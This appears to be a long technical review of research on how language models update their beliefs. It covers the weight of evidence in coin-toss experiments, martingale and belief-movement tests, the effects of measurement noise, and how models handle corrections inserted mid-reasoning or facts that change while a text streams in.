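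A model's actions sometimes contradict its stated belief. Okcu and colleagues give three examples of a model correctly reporting a wall in one direction and then trying to walk into it. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found that models' bets did not match their confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was often a useful guide to whether they were right, yet the models kept answering when errors carried heavy penalties and declining would have scored better.

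Some of these contradictions may come from differences between the questions. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) had three open models play simple card games with hidden information. Two models' moves matched their stated beliefs somewhat more often than chance, but the third's did not. However, the question about beliefs described an opponent who could not be exploited, while the question about moves described no opponent.

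For an event study, the best main measure of a model's belief is probably the probability it states in a discarded copy, since this has a scale and predicts the decisions of strong models well. The model's actions at two or three thresholds are a good check on the stated probability, especially for weaker models.

### Content and weight

Even a perfect reading of a model's current belief doesn't show how firmly the model holds it. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish a belief's content, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it counts for. The weight of evidence is a separate quantity that describes a piece of new evidence and is measured in decibans.

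Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in 2 tosses, and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If both began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, then after *k* heads in *n* tosses they should expect heads next with probability (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), which is 50% for each of them. One more head takes the first person to 60% and the second only to 51%. Before that toss, their beliefs had the same content but different weights, 2 and 40.

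Weight matters when the evidence also bears on an unknown rate, such as the bias of a coin or how often a new release fails. It didn't matter in the payment service calculation because the likelihood ratio was known to be 16. A reasoner who starts at 20% should then reach 80%, however it arrived at the 20%.

### Measuring weight with a coin

Li and colleagues gave models a description of a coin with an unknown bias, followed by up to 64 tosses. Each model saw the tosses listed in order in some trials and only the counts in others. An ideal observer would treat the two identically, because the order carries no information. The researchers then added new tosses, usually 16, and asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next one.

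They repeated this with different proportions of heads in the old and new tosses, and fitted a line to the answers:

later reading = *c* + *a* × old proportion + *S* × new proportion

The slope *a* is the influence that the old evidence still has, *S* is the influence of the new evidence, and *c* is a constant. With *m* new tosses, the weight of the old belief is

*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*

For an ideal observer, *a* is *n* / (*n* + *m* + 2) and *S* is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 2), so *w* equals *n*, the number of old tosses. The following example uses 64 old tosses, 16 new ones and invented model answers.

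| Heads in old tosses | Heads in new tosses | Ideal observer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25.6% | 26% |
| 25% | 75% | 35.4% | 42% |
| 75% | 25% | 64.6% | 58% |
| 75% | 75% | 74.4% | 74% |

Raising the old proportion by 50 points, with the new one held at 25%, raises the model's answer by 32 points, so *a* is 32/50, or 0.64. Raising the new proportion by 50 points raises the answer by 16 points, so *S* is 0.32. The weight *w* is therefore 16 × 0.64 / 0.32 = 32. The model treats the 64 old tosses as if they were 32, so it over-reacts to the new ones. For the ideal observer, *a* is 0.78 and *S* is 0.195, which gives a weight of 64. If a model squeezes all its answers toward 50%, *a* and *S* shrink by the same factor and *w* stays the same.

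### What sixty-four tosses were worth

Li and colleagues measured this weight in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The models answered without reasoning first. Every entry in the table should be 64.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
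| Qwen3 (8) | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3 (12) | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3 (27) | – | – | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8 (27) | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3 (32) | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5 (122) | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3 (235) | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 (397) | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The dashes mark cases with too few usable answers. Llama's 25 means little, because its estimate hardly followed the record at all.

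The 64 tosses carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when presented as a written record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The weights were off by an average factor of 2.1 in the six smaller models and 2.5 in the three largest, so size did not help. The direction of the error also varied. Qwen3.8 would over-react to new tosses after reading a record and under-react after reading a summary of the same record.

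The wording of the question also mattered. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave a source's statement of the probability of heads as much weight as 288 tosses when asked about the next hundred tosses, and as much as 10 tosses when asked about the next one. An ideal observer would answer both questions with the same probability.

Some of these averages also combine very different answers. After the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 read a summary and then new tosses, 74% of its answers about the next hundred tosses repeated the old proportion. Its weight of 100 is therefore an average of these answers and others that reflected the new evidence.

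Li and colleagues also made a simpler comparison, without the regression, in the six smaller models. They paired records with summaries that had produced estimates within two percentage points of each other, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the two estimates moved equally.

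### Why the form of the evidence matters

Li and colleagues suggest that these models look back at the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence. The strength of a belief would then depend only on the evidence the model recovers each time.

Researchers tested whether Llama-3.1 relies on the earlier tosses themselves rather than a running count by blocking its attention to the first 48 of 64 tosses after it had read all 64. The weight of the record, measured from the token probabilities for the next toss, fell from 14 tosses to 4, and the record's influence on the current prediction fell to about a third of its previous level. A running count stored at the last 16 tosses should have survived, because the model had processed those tosses with the first 48 in view. The result fits the explanation that the model relies on the earlier tosses directly, but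 it doesn't rule out that some of the weight is stored elsewhere.

Reasoning before answering largely solved the problem. Three of the Qwen models wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, and the 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The answers followed the written counts even when these were wrong. In 179 of the 183 cases where a miscount by Qwen3.8 should have changed its answer, the answer matched the miscount. Counting was also slow. For a record of 64 tosses, the median answer took about 1,900 to 11,000 tokens, depending on the model.

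Leading commercial models did better. Claude Opus 5.5, which always reasons, gave a weight of 66 to both the record and the summary, and Gemini 4 Argon gave them 58 to 64 with reasoning switched off. GPT-6 Sol, also with reasoning off, gave the record a weight of 67 to 72 but the summary only 39 to 49.

### Beliefs installed by altering activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can change a model's answer without giving it any evidence by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to its activations. Li and colleagues built a steering vector from the difference in activations between records of coin tosses with 75% heads and records with 25% heads. They added it once, as the model finished reading a record of sixteen tosses. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, the prediction changed about as much as if the record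 had been different.

Sixteen new tosses then removed most of the change that steering had installed in Llama-3.1 and Qwen3. Llama-3.1 kept at most 12% of it and Qwen3 at most 24%, while each kept over 40% of a difference that came from real tosses. A neutral passage of the same length left the installed belief in place, so the new evidence must have removed it. Qwen3.8, however, kept 34% to 61% of the installed change and 29% of a difference from real tosses. This might be because most of its layers carry a running state forward instead of looking back at the text, but it was the only such model in the steering test.

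Steering can also disturb parts of a belief that a single number doesn't show. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model predict numbers drawn from a bell curve. When they steered it in a straight line from an average of 300 toward 700, the predictions centred on 500 were far more spread out than they should have been. Without steering, when the numbers themselves switched from an average of 300 to 700, the centre of the predictions moved quickly, but their spread took about 300 tokens to settle. In an event study that tracked only the centre, the revision would have appeared complete too early.

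### Why matching on the prior is not enough

Two runs can hold the same belief before an event and still react differently to it. Suppose two agents monitoring a new software release both estimate its failure rate at 5%. One has the full log of requests in its context window, and the other has only a summary. The same ten failures may change their estimates by different amounts, and a researcher who matched the agents on their 5% estimates might wrongly conclude that one reasons better about failures.

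Forking a run from a saved state avoids this problem within each pair, because both copies start with the same text. The problem returns when a study compares different models, long runs with short ones, or full histories with summaries. In those comparisons, the experimenter can fork an extra copy before the event, give it evidence of known strength, and report the resulting weight alongside the prior. The wording of the question and whether the model may reason before answering should stay the same throughout, since both can change the weight.

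### Limits of coin tasks

Coin tosses are independent and equally informative, so the counts of heads and tails contain all the evidence, and a model can restore the weight of 64 tosses by counting them. A diagnosis usually offers nothing so simple to count, because log lines vary in strength, often repeat one another and may come from a faulty collector. Li and colleagues found a hint of this difficulty in the coin task itself. When the only evidence was a source's statement about the coin, the three reasoning models had no counts to use and chose different rules. Qwen3.8 most often answered from the new tosses alone, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 most often calculated how likely the source was to be right.

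The detailed pattern may not carry over to other models either. Li and colleagues fixed seven predictions, based on the three smallest models, before testing the next three. The predictions that the weight of evidence would depend on the question and on the evidence's form held in five of six tests. The predictions about exactly how it would depend on them, such as how fast a summary's weight grows with the count it contains, held in only three of eight.

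## How can a revision be judged when nobody knows the right answer?

The log line in the payment example is worth 12 decibans because the example gives its frequencies, but real evidence rarely comes with them. Nobody can say exactly how much a scandal should change an election forecast, or how much one critical review should lower a paper's chance of being accepted at a conference. Even so, a rational reasoner's beliefs have to be consistent with one another over time and match outcomes on average. Researchers can check both without knowing the likelihood ratio of any single piece of evidence.

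### The martingale property

The martingale property is the rule that a rational reasoner's next change of belief cannot be predicted from its present belief. A forecaster at 60% who expected to be at 70% after tomorrow's news would already have reason to say 70%. The rule applies only to the direction of the change, not its size. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* that a reasoner that has already seen most of the evidence can predict that its next change will be small.

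In the payment example, a model that assigns 20% to a read-only database should expect to find the failed-write line in 20 of every 100 such outages. Finding the line raises its belief to 80%, and not finding it lowers the belief to 5%. The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5%, which is the original 20%. Yamin and colleagues used this averaging rule to test models' stated probabilities. They note that a model could report its beliefs truthfully and still fail, because the beliefs may be inconsistent.

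### The Martingale Score

He and Shirado turned the property into a measurement. They take many questions, record the belief before and after some reasoning, and fit a line:

change in belief = *c* + *M* × prior belief

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score, and for a rational reasoner it should be zero. Here are five invented questions.

| Prior | Posterior | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | −6 |
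| 30% | 31% | +1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 71% | +1 |
| 90% | 94% | +4 |

The priors lie −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40 points from their mean. Multiplying each distance by the change beside it and adding the products gives 400. The squared distances add up to 4,000, so *M* is 400/4,000, or 0.10. Each extra 10 points of prior belief goes with one extra point of upward change. High beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which He and Shirado call belief entrenchment. A negative score would mean that beliefs tend to move back toward the middle.

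The study tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The models forecast real events, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step (chain-of-thought) or debated a copy of itself. It did so with no special instruction, with an instruction to think critically, and with an instruction to argue only for its existing belief.

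The score was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought settings. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for paper review. The paper review figure matches the average of the absolute scores, and counting the three negative scores as negative lowers it to about 0.057. With debate, 12 of the 18 forecasting scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

The effects of these small numbers build up because they apply to each step of reasoning. If beliefs of 50% tend not to change, a score of 0.037 would raise a belief from 70% to about 79% in ten steps.

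Higher scores also went with worse forecasts. In the chain-of-thought settings, a score near zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the result of always answering 50%, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score slightly worse than 0.25. This compares different combinations of model and instruction, so something else about a combination could cause both its high score and its poor forecasts. He and Shirado did not establish the link for paper review, where the conference's decisions are erratic.

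### Does a positive score show entrenchment?

A positive score can also come from an underconfident first guess. Suppose a model's information justifies 70% on some questions and 30% on others, but its first guesses are 68% and 32%. It then reasons its way to the correct figures. The higher guess rises by 2 points and the lower one falls by 2, so *M* is 4/36, or 0.11, which is above all three of the averages that He and Shirado report. The model's first guesses were wrong, but its reasoning corrected them.

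Comparing accuracy before and after the reasoning can separate the two explanations, because entrenchment should make forecasts worse and correcting a first guess should make them better. He and Shirado found a small overall tendency for beliefs to move toward the truth, which suggests that correction accounts for part of the positive scores. The results of instructing models to argue only for their existing belief support the entrenchment explanation. On forecasting questions, this instruction doubled the average score from 0.031 to 0.062, as expected if the score reflects entrenchment, and beliefs got no closer to the truth. But all three negative chain-of-thought scores also came from this instruction, in paper review, so the score does not reliably reflect entrenchment on every task.

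He and Shirado's method of measuring beliefs may also bias the score. They gave a second model, GPT-4o, the whole chain of reasoning at once and had it estimate a probability for every step, including the starting point. They told it to use only the steps up to that point, but it could see how the reasoning ended. If the ending influenced its first rating even slightly, a perfectly rational model would get a positive score. In the payment example, a rater that shifted its first rating a tenth of the way toward the final belief would put the starting belief at 26% in runs that end at 80%, and at 18.5% in runs that end at 5%. Belief would then appear to rise after high first ratings and fall after low ones. Other raters, including two people, broadly agreed with GPT-4o, but raters who all see the ending could share this error. Showing the rater one step at a time would remove it.

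The experiment also tests how beliefs drift during reasoning more than how they respond to new evidence, because the models received their information at the start. *M* can be computed for external evidence too, but a model that entrenches its beliefs while reasoning may still react strongly to new facts.

### Comparing revisions with outcomes

If outcomes eventually become known, they can show whether revisions were too large or too small. Economists use a regression made standard by Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko in 2015:

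forecast error = *a* + *b* × forecast revision

The forecast error is the outcome minus the revised forecast. Suppose news justifies raising an inflation forecast from 2% to 4%. A forecaster who goes only to 3% has revised by 1 point, and inflation will on average be 1 point above that forecast, so the slope *b* is 1. A forecaster who goes to 5% has revised by 3 points, and inflation will on average be 1 point below the forecast, so *b* is −1/3. As *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023) explains, a positive slope means under-reaction and a negative slope means over-reaction.

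*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) applied the regression to a language model that saw 40 values of a random series and forecast the next two. Because the model forecast two values ahead each time, every value had an earlier and a later forecast, and the revision was the difference between them. The slope was negative in all six versions of the series, which differed in how long a shock lasted.

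For yes-or-no hypotheses, Igoe and colleagues use a version in log-odds. They group a model's revisions by size and compare how often the hypotheses in each group proved true with how often they did after near-zero revisions from similar starting beliefs. If the odds of truth after 12-deciban revisions are only 6 decibans higher than after near-zero ones, the slope is 0.5 and the revisions are twice as large as they should be. A slope of 1 is correct, below 1 means over-reaction, and above 1 means under-reaction. Subtracting 1 gives a counterpart to the economists' *b*. Every model they tested on biological evidence had a slope below 1.

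This slope leaves out cases in which the stated probability did not change. Those made up 1% of updates for one tested model and 68% for another. A model could therefore leave its probability unchanged in most cases, revise it correctly in the rest, and get a perfect slope. A study should report the share of unchanged probabilities next to the slope.

A single slope can also hide opposite errors. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) found that forecasts of companies' revenues under-reacted to moderate news, but that the pattern changed for large revisions. The regression should use the revisions of individual runs rather than their average, because when forecasters have different information, their average can move too slowly even if each forecaster is rational.

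### Movement and uncertainty reduction

A person who keeps changing their mind should be learning something. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn this idea into a test that doesn't require knowing likelihood ratios or outcomes. They define the uncertainty of a belief *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They define movement as the sum of squared changes in belief. For a rational reasoner, average movement equals the average reduction in uncertainty.

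Their example is someone who watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads.

| Tosses | Belief in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16. The uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, also 3/16, and ends at zero, so the two are equal.

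The equality follows from the martingale property. For a single step from *p* to *q*, a little algebra gives

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2*p* − 1) × (*p* − *q*)

A rational reasoner's average *q* equals *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero. If beliefs above 50% tend to fall and beliefs below 50% tend to rise, movement exceeds uncertainty reduction. When a belief starts at exactly 50%, the first factor is zero, so the test misses any error in the revision, even if the reasoner always goes from 50% to 75%.

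One sequence of beliefs can be enough to show too much movement. On a question that eventually resolves, a rational reasoner who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69. Eleven swings between 25% and 75% would exceed that. Too little movement is much harder to establish from one case, so detecting under-reaction requires many cases. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who wins only by avoiding a gaffe every day until the vote. Each day without a gaffe, a rational observer's belief in a win rises slightly, so it can reach certainty with almost no total movement.

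Among over three thousand people forecasting world events, belief movement was 20% greater than uncertainty reduction. In a large sports betting market, the two were about equal after rapid price changes that looked like trading noise were removed.

Excess movement does not identify its own cause. Giving new evidence too much weight produces it, and so does giving the prior too little.

### What noise does to these tests

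A model asked the same question twice may give two different probabilities. This noise makes even a perfect reasoner appear to over-react in all the tests described so far.

| Measure | Rational value | Sign of over-reaction | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale Score | 0 | Negative | Lowers it |
| Slope of forecast error on revision | 0 | Negative | Lowers it |
| Slope in log-odds | 1 | Below 1 | Lowers it |
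| Movement minus uncertainty reduction | 0 | Positive | Raises it |

Take the Martingale Score first. If chance makes the first reading 5 points too high, the prior looks 5 points higher and the change looks 5 points lower. High priors then seem to precede falls. For a rational reasoner, the expected score is

−(variance of the noise) / (variance of the true priors + variance of the noise)

If true priors have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the score is −25/425, or about −0.06, which is enough to hide the average entrenchment of 0.037 that He and Shirado measured on forecasting questions. If their rater's errors were independent from step to step, the real entrenchment was stronger than they reported. But the rater filled in every step in a single reply, so its errors were probably related.

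Noise lowers the slope in log-odds because part of each measured revision is chance and doesn't predict outcomes. If correct revisions have a standard deviation of 4 decibans and each reading has noise of 2 decibans, a perfect reasoner's slope drops from 1 to about 0.67. Igoe and colleagues warn that this effect exaggerates over-reaction in their results, since they sampled only one answer at each point from most of their models.

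Noise in the readings of a belief adds twice its variance to measured movement at every step. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a rational reasoner over 20 signals and found the effect modest. Measured movement was 2% too high when 95% of readings of a 50% belief fell within a 10-point range, and 8% too high when the range was 20 points.

Akke and colleagues show that the bias can matter more when another model rates the beliefs. They simulated a rational agent and added as much noise as they estimated in their own ratings. The agent's Martingale Score was −0.035, which would look like over-reaction. They then predicted the next change from the previous round's belief instead of the current one. The noise in that earlier rating does not affect the next change, and the score became 0.002.

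They used this correction on five models that chose chemistry and biology experiments and received the results in rounds. The corrected scores were still negative and movement was still excessive, so the models over-reacted to the results. He and Shirado found entrenchment, but the models in their study received no new data between readings, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

Noise makes a belief jump one way and then back, so Akke and colleagues estimate it from how often consecutive changes reverse each other, and subtract it from the measured movement. But a model that overshoots to 94% and returns to 80% at the next step produces the same reversal, so the correction would remove some real over-reaction along with the noise.

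In an event study, the experimenter can avoid this problem by asking several copies of the same saved state for their belief, then discarding the copies. The spread of their answers measures the noise, so it doesn't have to be inferred from reversals. The experimenter can also use one copy's answer as the predictor and another's as the starting point for measuring the change, so that the same error doesn't affect both.

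Some of this variation may be more than measurement error. Augenblick and Rabin argue that random fluctuations in a person's actual opinion are themselves irrational. The same applies to a model that acts on whichever answer it happens to produce. Averaging over copies describes the model's typical belief, but a company running a single copy also gets the random variation around it.

### Checking a model against its own probabilities

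Another approach measures the model's likelihoods as well as its beliefs, and checks whether they agree. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) took three sets of token probabilities from separate runs of a model: the probability of each of two options before the evidence, the probability of the evidence text given each option, and the probability of each option after the evidence. Dividing one evidence probability by the other gives the model's own likelihood ratio. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the logarithms of these ratios and the changes in the model's log-odds.

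Across 6,460 comparisons, the coefficient generally rose with model size, from about 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models tested. All the models had at most about 15 billion parameters and were trained only to predict text.

A correlation ignores scale, so a model that gave all evidence a third of its proper weight could still score a perfect 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope from regressing the actual changes in belief on the changes implied by the model's own likelihoods. The slope was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the models they tabulate. Taken at face value, this means the models changed their beliefs less than half as much as their likelihoods implied.

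But these likelihoods are probabilities of specific wording, so they could make a model appear to under-react when it doesn't. The slope was lower where the evidence was less probable as text. Differences in wording that change the implied likelihood ratio but not the belief would also flatten the slope. Noise in the implied ratios therefore produces apparent under-reaction, while noise in the measured revisions produces apparent over-reaction.

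Using separate runs may add further inconsistency. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that stronger models' beliefs were mostly coherent within one conversation, but that beliefs collected across different conversations often broke basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all the alternatives must add up to 100%.

### Why passing is not enough

A model that ignores all the evidence and never revises its beliefs passes most of these tests. Its Martingale Score is zero, its movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero, and it has no revisions to compare with outcomes. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test cannot detect when someone misses a signal or updates consistently from false assumptions about the world.

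Tests based on the martingale property are also weak at detecting revisions that are too large or too small. A model that gives the log line half the correct weight goes from 20% to 50% when the line appears, and to about 10% when it doesn't. Its average posterior is 18.2%, only 1.8 points below the prior. A model that gives the line one and a half times the correct weight averages 20.7%. Both errors are serious in a single outage, but an experimenter would need a great many outages to detect them with these tests.

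Failing a coherence test doesn't prove that a model's answers are worse. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured the information processing gap, the distance between a model's actual update and the one Bayes' rule would derive from the model's own probabilities. Some ways of having a model take in evidence gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on learned rules of thumb, which often did better on the task.

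Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities are inaccurate. Suppose a model believes that the failed-write line appears in 40% of outages with other causes, when the true figure is 5%. Bayes' rule would then raise its confidence in the diagnosis from 20% to only 33%. If the model instead jumped to 75% because the line looked alarming, it would be incoherent but much closer to the correct 80%. Training it to follow its own likelihoods would make its diagnoses worse unless the training also corrected the 40%.

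## How quickly do models catch up when the facts change mid-task?

A correct revision is of little use if it comes after the model has acted on the old facts. Suppose an engineer tells the model, halfway through the payment diagnosis, that the outage began at 9:40, not 9:10. The model has to find every conclusion that depended on the 9:10 start and rework it. Researchers have studied how quickly models catch up when half-finished calculations are corrected, facts change in a story, or a series of numbers jumps. These experiments measure time differently, so a model that looks fast in one may not be fast in another.

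### Corrections in the middle of a calculation

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted these traces with corrections. They write the normal process as

*M*(*q*) → (*r*, *a*)

where the model *M* takes a question *q* and produces a trace *r* and an answer *a*. To interrupt it, they keep only the first part of the trace, up to a fraction *X* of its full length, add an update *u*, and let the model continue to a new answer *a*′:

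*M*(*q*, *r* up to *X*, *u*) → (*r*′, *a*′)

They set *X* at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and measured how often *a*′ was correct for the updated question.

In one problem, four school grades each send 12 students to an escape room that holds six at a time, and each group takes 45 minutes, so the eight groups need 360 minutes in total. A correction then changes the figures to 10 students per grade and eight at a time, so five groups need 225 minutes. A model that ignores the correction will answer 360.

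The researchers made these problems by altering existing ones, so each correction restored the original. A model might therefore have answered correctly by remembering the original problem. To check, they gave models the altered problems with no correction, and almost none of the models' answers matched the original answers. This makes a correct answer after an interruption good evidence that the model used the correction.

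The problems came from GSM8K (school-level mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics), AIME (an American mathematics competition) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The main models were the open-weight Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. Later corrections reduced accuracy more whether the researchers measured their position as a fraction of the trace or by the length of text already written.

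The experiment varies when the correction arrives but scores only the final answer, so it doesn't measure how quickly models adjust. A model that adjusted within 50 tokens would get the same score as one that took 5,000.

### Self-doubt

In many of the failed traces, the model mentioned the correction and then questioned it. In one programming problem, a jury gives each band a score from 0 to *y*, and the correction changes the range to 1 to *y*. The model repeated the correction, pointed out that the original problem gave a different range, and went back and forth between the two. Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt. It occurred even though the models' standing instructions included a warning that the user might send updates and a description of the format.

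The researchers used GPT-5 to classify the errors at the 30% cut, and it classified about 80% of them as showing self-doubt. They also labelled 50 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on 88% of them. Self-doubt was more common in mathematics than in programming, and GPT-OSS-20B showed little of it.

But the researchers classified only the failures. If models also questioned the correction in most successful runs, self-doubt would do little to explain why the others failed.

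A better test is to remove the model's doubt about the update and see whether accuracy recovers. Wu and colleagues added a statement, in the model's own voice, that it had verified the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning. This eliminated the loss of accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 but only reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench, where Qwen3 in particular still struggled. A paraphrase of the statement worked about as well, so the effect doesn't depend on the exact wording.

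### Is it sensible to doubt the correction?

These corrections appeared inside the model's reasoning, whereas a user's message normally arrives outside it. A model might reasonably treat such a passage as possibly its own mistake or an instruction planted by an attacker. It probably can't determine the source by inspecting the text. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) tested whether models could detect that someone had altered the first half of their reasoning, and found that accuracy was only modestly above chance, and often below it.

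Doubt can also help a model recover when its reasoning is disrupted. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted text such as false mathematical facts, wrong steps and unrelated paragraphs into the reasoning of nine open models. The models usually still reached the right answer. Expressions of doubt, which normally appear in about 15% of sentences, became much more common after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. Adding the word "Wait" after an insertion often helped. For logic problems interrupted early by the start of an unrelated piece of reasoning, adding "Wait" increased the share that models solved in most of their attempts by 20.5 percentage points.

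The two experiments differ in what the model can check. It can test a false mathematical fact against the rest of its knowledge, but only the user knows whether the escape room holds six students or eight. Doubting new information, which works well against false facts, may therefore fail when the user changes the question.

The models also had less reason to doubt the correction because the warning in the standing instructions gave them grounds to expect corrections in exactly this format. Since they had to give a single answer, they should have used the corrected figures instead of the old ones if they thought the correction even slightly more likely than not to be genuine. In a real conversation, a model could also state its doubt and ask the user.

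The vouching text worked on the easier problems, which shows that the models were able to use the correction there. Their doubt may still have been reasonable, because the text supplied the information a reasonable doubter would want. The text also told the models to revise their reasoning, so trust may not have been what made the difference. To separate these effects, an experimenter could give some models only the claim that the update was genuine and others only the instruction to use it. They could also attach the vouching text to false corrections. A model that accepted those as readily as true ones would be easy to manipulate.

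Another comparison gives some support to the idea that the source of a correction affects how models respond to it. When Wu and colleagues ended the model's reasoning and sent the correction as an ordinary user message, accuracy was higher than with the bare insertion, though slightly lower than with the vouching text. However, Qwen3 and Magistral often produced badly formatted output after these messages, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

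On AIME, models still lost accuracy after reading that the correction was verified, so doubt about the source can't explain the whole loss. Part of the difficulty is probably reworking a long calculation built on the wrong figures.

### Is it cheaper to start again?

The alternative is to discard the trace and restart the model with the corrected question. If the corrected question takes as much reasoning as the original, restarting after a fraction *X* of the original trace brings the total to 1 + *X* times the original length. A restart at 90% therefore produces a total of 190% of the original length.

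With the vouching text, continuing usually took fewer tokens than restarting. GPT-OSS did especially well on programming problems, where its accuracy stayed level no matter how late the correction came and its reasoning never exceeded 110% of the original length. When a late correction greatly reduces a model's accuracy, as on AIME, restarting may be worth the extra tokens.

### Interrupting closed models

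Wu and colleagues could not run the same experiment on closed models, because the companies behind them don't let outsiders edit a model's reasoning midway. Instead, they switched off the internal reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and had it write its working as part of its answer. The model also showed self-doubt, which the vouching text partly reduced. But it performed far worse than usual in this mode, so the result is weak evidence about how it normally reasons.

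Interrupting a closed model is easier between actions, because the software that runs an agent controls what the model reads next. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this with 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. They ran each task once, then replayed the first 60% of that run and inserted a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. They plotted the share of tasks completed within *k* actions of the message.

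When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty, compared with 13% without the message. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed about 33% within ten actions and 38% within thirty. For both models, about 90% of the eventual successes came in the first ten actions. On tasks where the message corrected a mistake, most models almost never succeeded without it, so nearly all their successes depended on using the correction.

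In these successful runs, the model took at most ten actions to absorb the message. It may have absorbed it sooner, because a task that requires eight more clicks takes at least eight actions even if the model understands the message at once. The failures are harder to interpret because the comparison runs never received the new information, so they don't show how many tasks Opus would have completed with full instructions from the start.

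### Facts that change as a text streams in

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) track a model's answers for longer in *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* In their benchmark, OAKS, the model reads a long text in passages of about 2,000 tokens and answers the same questions after every passage. One part uses 39 novels. For example, one question about *Around the World in Eighty Days* is how Phileas Fogg is currently travelling, and the answer changes from a steamer to a train to an elephant. The other part scatters simple facts about people moving between rooms and handling objects through 65 passages of unrelated fiction. In both parts, the correct answer to a question changes 4.7 times on average.

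The model receives the text so far but not its own earlier answers, so asking the question repeatedly can't influence it. Gemini 3 Pro was right 66.3% of the time on the scattered facts and 75.5% on the novels. The open models averaged 33.0% and 52.9%.

Kim and colleagues label each answer by comparing it with the model's previous one. When the correct answer has just changed, adaptability means switching to the new correct answer, and stubbornness means keeping an old answer that is wrong. When the correct answer has not changed, lag means switching to it late, volatility means switching to a wrong answer, and obstinacy means repeating a wrong one. The table gives these rates for the scattered facts, with adaptability and stubbornness as percentages of the passages where the correct answer changed and the other three as percentages of the passages where it didn't.

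| Model | Adaptability | Stubbornness | Lag | Volatility | Obstinacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 31.6 | 27.9 | 12.2 | 27.0 | 35.6 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 39.1 | 14.6 | 12.8 | 46.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 34.3 | 22.4 | 8.9 | 36.7 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3 (30B), reasoning | 39.6 | 18.2 | 13.0 | 37.7 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.2 | 27.2 | 8.3 | 20.6 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 49.3 | 11.3 | 15.6 | 27.3 | 12.6 |

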